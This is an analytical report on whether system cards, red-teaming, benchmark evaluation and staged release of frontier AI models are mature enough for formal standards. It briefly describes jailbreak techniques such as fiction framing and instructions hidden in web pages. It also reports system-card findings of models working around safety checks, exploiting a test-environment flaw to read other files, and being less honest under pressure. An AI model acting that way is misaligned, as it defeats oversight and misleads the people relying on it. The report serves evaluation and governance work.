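# How Mature Are Documentation, Red-Teaming, Evaluation and Staged Release for Frontier AI Models?

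## The four practices and what makes a practice ready for a standard

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have adopted four practices around each release: they test the model for dangerous abilities, have people attack it, publish a report on it, and widen access to it in steps. These practices began as voluntary, but governments and standards bodies are now writing them down as requirements they can hold companies to.

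Whether that makes sense depends on how good the underlying methods are, which varies a lot. Prescribing a form that a developer must fill in about a model is much easier than prescribing a measurement of how easily someone could misuse it. One practice can include both, so a single verdict on "red-teaming" or "evaluation" would be too coarse to be much use. It makes more sense to judge the form, the procedure, the measurement and the pass mark separately.

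### One model, from training to release

When a company finishes training a model, nobody knows in detail what it can do, because training improves a model across the board and its ability in any one field only shows up when someone tests for it. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model questions and tasks in fields where high ability would be dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons, and score the results. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its ability. The company then compares the scores with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it has promised to add stronger safeguards.

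Suppose the model does well enough in biology to cross one of these thresholds, so the company trains it to refuse certain requests and adds a filter that blocks suspicious conversations. The next step is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail. They might present a forbidden request as fiction, spread it over fifty innocent-looking messages, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the forbidden output or action.

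Documentation covers the company's internal records and, above all, the system card, a report published with a model that describes its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. The system card grew out of a shorter document, the model card. Most outsiders can see the previous two steps only through the system card, and the company decides what goes in it.

The company can also release the model in stages. It might start with its own staff, then add a few dozen outside testers, then approved customers such as security firms, and finally the public, with checks between the steps. If an approved customer finds a way round the biology filter, the company can repair the filter while a few hundred people have access instead of many millions. This works as long as the model runs on the company's own machines, because a developer cannot take back the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)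 once it has published them.

### What a formal standard is

Most formal international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of both are national standards bodies. Part 2 of their shared rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, defines a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, and its wording can then matter a great deal.

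Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantive issue. The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto.

A proposed project must be approved by two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with at least four or five of them promising experts. A working group of those experts writes a draft. The committee circulates it, answers every comment it receives, and repeats this until the chair sees consensus. The draft then goes to all the national bodies for a vote, and usually to a second vote on the final text. A two-thirds majority shows agreement but does not show that a test predicts anything, although the experts involved may well catch a bad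 test.

### Why the type of document matters

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, and the choice between them is a rough indicator of how settled a subject is. ISO/IEC distinguish them as follows:

| Document | When a committee uses it | Can it contain requirements? | Final vote | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Consensus on the technical content | Yes | Two-thirds of participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No fixed limit; first review within five years |
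| Technical Specification | Subject still under development, or a draft standard that fell short | Yes | Two-thirds of participating countries in favour | No fixed limit; first review within five years |
| Publicly Available Specification | Urgent market need | Yes | Simple majority | Six years, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report | Information only, such as a survey or the state of the art | No | Simple majority | No fixed limit; first review within five years |

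For AI, the most important distinction is between the first two rows. An International Standard is meant for settled subjects, and ISO/IEC note that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. A committee can choose a Technical Specification when a subject is not yet settled. Two Technical Specifications on the same subject may compete, as long as neither contradicts an existing International Standard. Technical Specification status suggests that a subject is immature but doesn't prove it, because a committee can also fall back on one when the technology is ready but there aren't enough votes for an International Standard.

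AI testing is currently in the second row. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, an overview of how to test AI systems, was published as a Technical Specification in November 2025. The companion parts on verification and validation, on red-teaming (a draft with its own problems) and on systems that generate text are also designated Technical Specifications. The overview relies heavily on an older series of standards for testing ordinary software, which already covers how to plan, run and record a test. It explains how these standards apply to AI and adds tests of data quality and AI models. The committee therefore started with a settled basis for documenting tests, and the newer material concerns what to measure.

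Developing a standard also takes longer than the few months between frontier developers' model releases. A project for an International Standard normally has 36 months to reach its final vote, after which the central office cancels it automatically unless the committee has obtained the single extension of up to 12 months that ISO/IEC allow. A quick project can finish sooner, though not by much. At the default lengths, the ballot on the proposal takes 12 weeks, comments on the committee draft 8, the main vote 12 and the final vote 6, which adds up to 38 weeks of waiting for replies if no stage is repeated. A Technical Specification can skip the main vote and needs only one eight-week ballot on the finished draft.

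### Six criteria for readiness

There is no official test of whether a practice is ready for a standard. The nearest thing is a checklist from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. *The Transposition of Publicly Available Specifications into International Standards* (1999) guided outside organisations that wanted the committee to adopt their specifications. It covered a specification's completeness, clarity, testability, stability and availability, and the consensus behind it. The committee meant it to guide judgement and ruled out using it as a pass-or-fail test.

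That checklist leaves out whether meeting the specification tells you anything about the world beyond it. This is the main consideration for a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it hardly matters for a disk format, since two machines either can read the same disk or can't.

The six criteria below therefore draw on the JTC 1 checklist, the Directives, and two publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No standards body has issued these six as a list, and someone else could reasonably divide the subject differently.

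*Agreed meaning* comes first because the other criteria make little sense without it. In drug trials, investigators everywhere classify a side effect as "serious" on the same few grounds, such as death or hospital admission. ISO/IEC want a standard to be understandable to qualified people who didn't help write it. AI still lacks agreed definitions for some basic terms. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) listed red-teaming among the terms that still needed clearer and more consistent definitions.

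*Repeatability* is whether two competent teams that follow the same instructions get the same result. Crash-test laboratories achieve it by driving cars into the same kind of barrier at the same speed, with dummies built to a published specification. Standards bodies give committees extra time to test for it by not counting interlaboratory testing, where several laboratories try out the same method, towards the 36 months.

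*Validity* is whether a result indicates the real-world capability or risk that people take it to indicate. Even a perfectly repeatable result can lack it. The standard example is a heart-drug trial of the late 1980s. The drugs reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats, which was the accepted sign of benefit, but the trial found that they raised the death rate. NIST considered general methods for demonstrating validity ready for standardisation. It was more cautious about which tests work best for particular risks, including risks to safety, and left that question for further study.

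*Checkability* is whether an outsider can tell if a developer has met a requirement. A car regulator, for example, can check crash safety by buying a car from a dealer and crashing it. The ISO/IEC Directives allow only requirements that can be verified objectively, and they forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong". They also bar any requirement on a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify it reasonably quickly, and they do not accept a manufacturer's guarantee as a substitute. A rule that a model be "adequately robust against misuse", backed by the developer's assurance, would fail because the wording is too vague to verify objectively and the assurance cannot replace a test.

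A practice also needs *stability*, meaning that its method stays the same long enough to be worth standardizing. US regulators, for example, have used the same family of frontal-crash dummies since the 1980s. Every ISO or IEC document has a stability date, until which users can expect it not to change. The committee sets the date according to how mature the subject is, with a maximum of five years for a first edition. A test that is hard for this year's model may be trivial for next year's, so five years would be optimistic for most frontier AI tests.

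The last criterion is *track record*, meaning whether people have used the practice for long enough to see if it helps. US law has required evidence that a new drug works since 1962, so regulators have decades of approvals and withdrawals to learn from. AI standards have nothing comparable. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written for NIST that does not necessarily reflect its views, found no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing standards increases innovation or trust. Lane proposes spelling out in advance how a standard should lead to its goals, then comparing those it affects with a similar group it does not affect. This would be informative but slow and sometimes expensive. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* quotes Lane as saying that asking for standards will produce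 plenty of them, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted".

### How NIST sorted the topics

NIST tried to judge readiness in the 2024 plan using four criteria: whether there is a well-defined and widely recognised need for a standard, whether international involvement would improve it, whether having it soon would add much to its impact, and whether the scientific groundwork exists or could be built up. Only the last criterion is about maturity and the other three are about priority, so a place in the top tier is weaker evidence of readiness than it sounds.

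The top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", includes terminology, measurement methods, risk management, and transparency about systems and data. Topics in the second tier, such as shared test datasets and procedures for checking compliance, need more scientific work or must wait for other standards. Topics in the third tier, such as explaining why a model produced a given output, need substantial basic research.

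The entries in the top tier vary considerably in readiness. Model cards and similar disclosures are there because researchers have studied them well. Red-teaming is also there, under measurement methods, but as one of the protocols that may need further work before they can be standardised. NIST applied its tests qualitatively and said the field still had to work out how to assess readiness rigorously. The sorting is also more than two years old, since Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) made only minor editorial updates when they reissued the plan under the same title.

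NIST warned that a standard written before the science can support it can be unhelpful, counterproductive or technically incoherent. Not everyone concludes that rule-makers should wait, and the dispute now centers on the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers.

### Procedure and outcome

Much of the difficulty goes away if a rule does not try to say what result is good enough. Compare two rules that a lawmaker might write for the imagined model:

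- Before release, the developer shall give an outside team at least 200 hours to attack the model, and shall record every attack that succeeds.
- No more than one in a thousand attacks on the model shall succeed.

The first is a procedural requirement, which specifies what the developer must do and record. An auditor can check it from a contract and a log. The second is an outcome requirement, which sets a result the model must reach or stay below.

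It is hard to say what the second rule demands, even though it looks stricter. A developer could pass by having its testers send thousands of weak prompts, and two companies that both report a rate of one in a thousand may have faced quite different attackers. It is also unclear how safe a model with that rate would be. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, someone who made a thousand attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Red-teaming could therefore be ready for the first rule but far from ready for the second.

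The first rule has an equally plain weakness, which is that a developer can comply with it, record forty successful attacks, and release the model anyway. This is one reason standards bodies traditionally prefer to regulate results. ISO/IEC tell drafters to specify performance wherever possible. In their example, a standard for a table should set the stability and strength tests it must pass, rather than require four wooden legs. They also usually leave out requirements on how a product is made and rely on tests of the finished product. They allow exceptions, such as pressure vessels, where someone may have to inspect the manufacturing itself.

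Frontier AI currently looks more like the pressure vessel than the table. NIST would also like AI standards to be performance-based, but accepts that process-based frameworks matter most where there are no metrics for judging performance.

Documentation has the same problem, even though a system card only reports results and sets no pass mark. In the Directives, ISO/IEC take a similar approach to most complex products: they consider it impractical to specify every aspect of performance and prefer that the supplier provide a list of performance data. But the standard must specify how suppliers measure the values they state, and the approach is not acceptable for health and safety requirements. A law can require developers to publish a figure for how much their models help with dangerous biology. Without an agreed way to measure that help, two developers' figures could differ for reasons unrelated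 to their models.

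## System cards and the transparency reports that laws now require

The simplest documentation is a form to fill in, but frontier developers now use one document both to state facts about a model and to argue that it is safe enough to release.

### From two pages to two hundred

The form comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a page or two on nine subjects:

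- model details, such as the developer, version, date and licence
- intended use, including uses the developer advises against
- factors that might change performance, such as the group a person belongs to or the camera that took a photograph
- metrics, meaning the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the factors above
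- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, for which they gave separate error rates for older and younger men and women. The program does one job, so someone who knows its intended use and error rates knows most of what matters. Developers adopted the format widely but filled it in unevenly. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that developers completed the training section most consistently and most often skipped the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

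A general-purpose model is used for many tasks, so it has no single error rate. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages, most of them about what people might do with the model and how the company had tried to prevent the worst uses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has about 210 pages. The two names refer to one model. The public gets Fable, which has filters on biology and hacking, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Even at that length the card is shorter than its predecessor from June, which had 319 pages according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After a short introduction it has seven chapters:

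| Chapter | Pages | An example of what Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | The model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | It has the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company has released |
| Harmful requests | 18 | It handles single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models |
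| Work as an agent | 13 | A test of running influence campaigns was inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people |
| Alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 49 | In rare cases it worked around safety checks to finish a user's task |
| Model welfare | 27 | Its attitude to its own circumstances is mildly positive |
| Capabilities | 40 | It beats its predecessors on most tests |

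The passage on training data comes closest to the original model card, and it takes up less than a page. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but gives no quantities. It also explains how its web crawler behaves.

Other parts disclose findings that a company might prefer not to publish. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The 210-page card does not contain the full reasoning for that estimate, which is in a separate, partly redacted document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

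The company replaced the model ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new system card keeps much the same order of chapters. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in the part on training. The headings on behaviour have changed, and now include the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public software registries.

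### What the EU and California ask for

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

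| Subject | EU Model Documentation Form | California transparency report | Fact or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name, release dates, proof of authenticity, any earlier model it builds on | Developer's website, a way to contact it, release date | Fact |
| Inputs and outputs | Types of input and output, with maximum sizes | Languages and types of output | Fact |
| Design | Architecture and number of parameters | Nothing | Fact |
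| Use | Intended uses, acceptable-use policy, systems that can incorporate the model | Intended uses and general restrictions | Fact, since the company sets its own policy |
| Training process | Main steps, design choices and the reasons for them | Nothing | Mostly fact |
| Training data | Types, sources, amounts, selection, and checks for unsuitable or biased data | Nothing | Fact, except whether the checks were adequate |
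| Computing and energy | Training time, operations, energy, and how the company measured them | Nothing | Fact, though often an estimate |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing | How far they took part (large developers only) | Fact, loosely worded |
| Catastrophic risk | Nothing in this form; the Code handles it in a separate safety report | Summary of the assessments and their results (large developers only) | Judgement |

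The EU form collects many more facts than California's report, but fewer people see them. Companies that build products on the model receive some of the fields, the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the rest, and the public has no right to any of it. California's report is public, and its factual fields could fit on half a page. Companies can also publish those fields in a system card instead of a separate report.

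California leaves the last row of the table, the one most people care about, almost entirely to the developer. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but does not specify which tests to run or which results would be bad. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that redacts something for reasons such as trade secrets or security must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

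Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law again leaves the content of these policies to the company.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They argue that rules written too early may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. As it implements the law, California has to decide, among other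 things, how detailed the published frameworks must be. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

Companies don't have to produce either document until the model is ready for release. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that they disclose some of the same facts before training begins, including the expected dates, computing power, datasets and capability level. Sensitive details, such as the security of the computing cluster, would go only to governments. One advantage of the disclosures is that outsiders could check the figures against each other.

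A regulator could make such a check using the rule of thumb that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion parameters that trained on 50 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations. If its developer reported only 10^25, which is below California's limit, the regulator would have good reason to question the figure. The check is crude, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token and the rule leaves out the later stages of training, but no comparable calculation exists for checking a developer's statement that the risk is low.

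### How complete and comparable the documents are

The best-known measure of completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies, and the average was 40 out of 100, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the index had since added companies and revised its indicators. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions whose answers it has memorised.

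IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. IBM's models are not at the frontier, so it may have had less to lose by being open. The index counts disclosures and does not measure the quality of the tests behind them, so a company could in principle score well by thoroughly documenting weak safety work.

Some cards have arrived late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in late August. At least one recent card, the OpenAI card discussed in the review *GPT-5.6*, came out before its model's general release. California's SB 53 would now make late publication unlawful for any model it covers. The argument over GPT-4.1 could still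 recur, because the law's duty to publish depends on whether a model passes the computing threshold, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it does.

System cards are harder to compare than to find. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards so people can compare models, covers 28 models from nine developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which Free Systems puts at 28,000 words, came out two days after the card for Fable 5.1, so the two should be about as comparable as frontier cards get.

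Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and both examine how well their models can control what they write in their visible reasoning. Both also use ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Anthropic used it to measure its model's skill. In one section, OpenAI used the difficult problems to test whether its model would resist a planted temptation. OpenAI devotes 28 pages to whether people can monitor its model's reasoning, and Anthropic devotes 27 to its model's welfare.

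The overlap is weakest on how dangerous each model is, which is the most important question. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts biological ability into "High" and "Critical", whereas Anthropic uses the levels CB-1 and CB-2. Each company defined its own levels and chose its own tests, so nobody can rank the two models by reading the documents.

### Reporting a test so that others can judge it

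One remedy is to standardise how companies report a test, even if they keep choosing their own. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) drafted such a standard, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers chemical and biological benchmark tests, and comes with a three-page template. Its criteria fall into six groups:

- *Threat relevance:* what ability the test measures, why that ability matters for a real attack, and what score would cause concern.
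- *Construction and grading:* how many questions there are, how the developer scores them, and who checked the answers.
- *Elicitation:* which version of the model took the test, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its ability.
- *Model performance:* the results, with the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- *Baseline:* how people do on the same test, or why there is no such comparison.
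- *Interpretation:* how the results led to the conclusion, what results would have changed it, and whether anyone involved disagreed.

A score under STREAM measures the reporting and not the model. A dangerous model can have an excellent report.

The biology results for Fable 5.2 show where a good card still falls short. They come from an exercise with human participants, which STREAM's first version was not designed for, but most of its questions still apply. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports performance well. It gives the number of participants in each scenario (16), the share who thought the task would have been impossible in the available time without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 in the other), and the best feasibility score so far (3 out of 10). It also admits that teams had technical problems that may have been unrelated to the model's ability.

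The card's weak point is the interpretation of its results. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He disagreed with Anthropic on AI research, where he thought the model had crossed the relevant threshold, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold. The card can't settle that dispute because no trigger was stated in advance.

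Vishwarupe and colleagues want a stricter rule. They argue that published safety claims reverse the usual scientific practice, because developers disclose less when more depends on a claim. A routine machine learning result often comes with code, data and a fixed test, while a statement that outside testers found no dangerous uplift usually comes without the test protocol or the reason for the threshold. They rate the reproducibility of risk conclusions in model cards as near zero. That seems harsh for the longest cards, which describe their tests over dozens of pages, but outsiders generally can't rerun those tests.

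Their proposal applies to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has no power over a company's system card. The rule would transfer easily, though. Authors would list every safety claim, its scope, the material someone would need to evaluate it and the remaining uncertainty. They would then place each claim in one of three tiers:

- *Public:* anyone can get the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and rerun the test.
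- *Controlled:* the material is too dangerous to publish, so a confidential panel or approved auditors inspect it, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy.
- *Restricted:* nobody outside can inspect the material. The authors may mention the result as background, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

Consider how this would change a sentence in the summary of the card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic writes: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." (A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards.) The card has four pages on this testing further in, so the problem is with the sentence and not necessarily with the work. Read alone, it would be equally true if the company had looked for a month or for an afternoon. A version that met the rule for controlled claims might read as follows, with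 invented figures:

> Between 3 and 24 August, 14 outside testers and 6 employees spent 1,100 hours attacking the release version of Fable 5.1 with its launch filters on. They tried to get working help with 40 hacking tasks. We call a jailbreak critical if a single method succeeds on at least 30 of the tasks. The testers found no critical jailbreak, and their best method succeeded on 11. They could not see how the filters work, so an attacker with inside knowledge might do better. We are withholding the tasks and transcripts because they would help attackers, but an independent auditor has inspected them. The auditor's statement is in the appendix. This result does not apply if we change the filters.

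The new version is at least eight times as long and less reassuring. It also gives people something to disagree with. Someone might find 11 out of 40 alarming, or think 30 is a strange threshold, and the company would have to answer.

### Whether better documents make models safer

All of this could improve the documents without making the models any less dangerous. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was less honest under pressure and that the risk from misalignment had gone up, but released it anyway. That may well have been the right decision. But system cards and transparency reports can't stop a release by themselves, so they help only if people read them and act on them.

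Evidence on disclosure from other fields is mixed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell afterwards. The policy became a favourite example of disclosure that works, but Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data and found that a salmonella outbreak just before the change explained the apparent benefit. A restaurant grade is also easier to act on than a 210-page PDF, because it is a single letter that customers see at the door.

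SB 53's defenders could fairly reply that the law's immediate purpose is to produce evidence for later rules. That makes the accuracy of the evidence more important, and here Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, have the most developed answer. They accept that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to get secure access to non-public information, check the company's claims and publish conclusions, much as financial auditors do. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit provides:

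| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; their recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
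| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor with the access that AAL-2 implies could check most of the rewritten jailbreak claim, because the hours, the model version and the transcripts all leave records. The auditor could not establish whether 1,100 hours was enough, because there is no accepted answer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against relevant standards as well as the companies' own policies, but where no standard exists, an auditor can only confirm that a company followed the policies it set for itself. A company determined to deceive its auditors might also succeed at any assurance level that is feasible today.

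Frequent releases also make auditing difficult. Anthropic published cards for this line of models on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November. Brundage and colleagues recognise that an audit finding can go out of date within days, and propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. They would combine occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly. SB 53 requires none of this. A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it may report that none did.

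So the objection is right about documents on their own. But auditors need a definite claim to audit, and a sentence like the original one about jailbreaks contains little they can check.

### Which criteria the format and the content meet

The format, meaning the list of factual fields and the duty to publish by the release date, does well on *agreed meaning* because everyone understands a release date or a list of languages. The safety conclusions do badly because each developer defines terms such as "low risk" and "CB-1" for itself.

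*Repeatability* is also higher for factual entries than for risk judgments. Two competent people with access to the same company records should fill in most of the EU form identically. Developers must also explain on the form how they measured energy and computing, which at least exposes any differences in method. Two teams assessing catastrophic risk may disagree even after reading the same card. *Validity* is hardly an issue for a parameter count, but it is the main issue for a risk conclusion, because it depends on the underlying tests and a reporting template cannot fix those.

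Anyone can check online whether a transparency report appeared on time and has all its fields, so the format meets the *checkability* criterion. Verifying the figures requires inspection or the kind of cross-checking that Belfield describes. The safety conclusions are partly checkable if the company states them precisely and lets auditors see the records; otherwise, readers have to take the company's word for them.

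On *stability*, most of the nine subjects from 2019 are still recognisable in the fields that the EU and California chose. The layout of the cards is less stable. OpenAI moved its assessment of dangerous capabilities from chapter 10 in its September card to chapter 2 by November, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists corrections dated two days after its release, one of which changes the reported setting at which the model did best on a test. A standard would do better to specify the fields and require a dated list of changes than to prescribe chapter order.

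The format also has a reasonable *track record* of getting information published. Developers have used it for seven years and produced tens of thousands of examples, though many are incomplete. There is almost no track record of it reducing risk, and the first law requiring frontier developers to use it has been in force for less than a year.

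## Automated benchmark tests and the first official guides to running them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A program can put the questions to a model and score the replies with little human work, so benchmarks cost less than most other capability evaluations. In 2026 governments began to publish instructions for running them.

NIST released a draft of its guide, AI 800-2, in January. The draft came from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI for the US government. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the listed practices were already established. Comments closed on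 31 March, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version since.

The other guide is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July. The network's members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide is for outside evaluators who run tests that other people designed. It builds on the NIST draft, and the US belongs to the network, so the similarity of the two guides is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

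### From a question to a score

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know how well a new model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and a public benchmark has 200 questions on the subject. An evaluator who followed both guides would go through roughly seven steps:

1. *Define the target.* The evaluator writes down the purpose of the test and a precise definition of the ability. Separate skills should get separate scores. If the protocols are photographs of a notebook, for example, a poor score might only mean that the model can't read handwriting.
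2. *Choose a benchmark.* The evaluator reads some of the questions and checks that they are hard enough, that there are enough of them, and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The evaluator also records whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or is merely related to it.
3. *Fix the protocol*, which covers the questions, prompts, model settings and scoring. Scoring must be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to see each model at its best.
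4. *Elicit.* The evaluator tries out prompts and settings until the model performs at the level that the purpose of the test calls for.
5. *Run the test*, starting with a small batch to catch errors. The evaluator keeps all inputs and outputs, and records the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code.
6. *Debug.* The evaluator reads transcripts, looking for refusals, misread instructions and cheating, such as searching for the answers online. A large gap from the developer's published scores also needs investigating, because a faulty setup or hosting service can degrade a model.
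7. *Report.* According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST's draft asks for standard errors or confidence intervals, and for claims that stay within what the benchmark covers. It also suggests publishing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

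Small choices in the protocol can change a score greatly. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt scores 30% with one attempt and 83% with five (1 − 0.7^5). Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The network therefore wants evaluators to document how they combine attempts, along with the provider, the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) and whether safeguards were on. Even when all of this is documented, the same model may answer the same question differently on another day.

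The guides still use different terms. NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation". The network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. A shared glossary could fix this fairly easily.

### Tuning the test without fooling yourself

Elicitation is the hardest of these steps to write down. The network treats the search for good prompts and settings as an experiment, in which the evaluator changes something, records the change and looks at the effect. The risk is that the evaluator just picks the luckiest result. If someone tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 200 questions, and chance moves each score by about 1.6 points (one standard deviation), the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 3 points too high.

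The network's remedy, which it takes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is to split the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, for looking closely at how the model behaves
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the settings are final

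According to the network, tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The split makes the final score much less precise. With 200 questions, the evaluator might explore with 4, tune on 147 and report a result on 49. The standard error of a score of 80%, which is how far chance typically moves it, would then be 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 if all 200 questions counted. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more, so a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. With a small benchmark, the evaluator has to accept less tuning or a less precise score.

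A larger gap is the lack of a rule for when to stop working on prompts. One team might spend an afternoon on them and another a month. Both could document every change and keep the sets separate, yet publish different scores for the same model. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers, officials and company staff, lists the related problem that evaluators run tests with a fraction of the computing power that models get in real use. If customers let a model work for longer than the testers did, the reported score may be too low.

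### What the network left out

The network's guide covers only a part of what frontier developers test. It leaves out the following:

| Left out | What it involves | What the network says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find weaknesses | Out of scope, even where testers can automate it |
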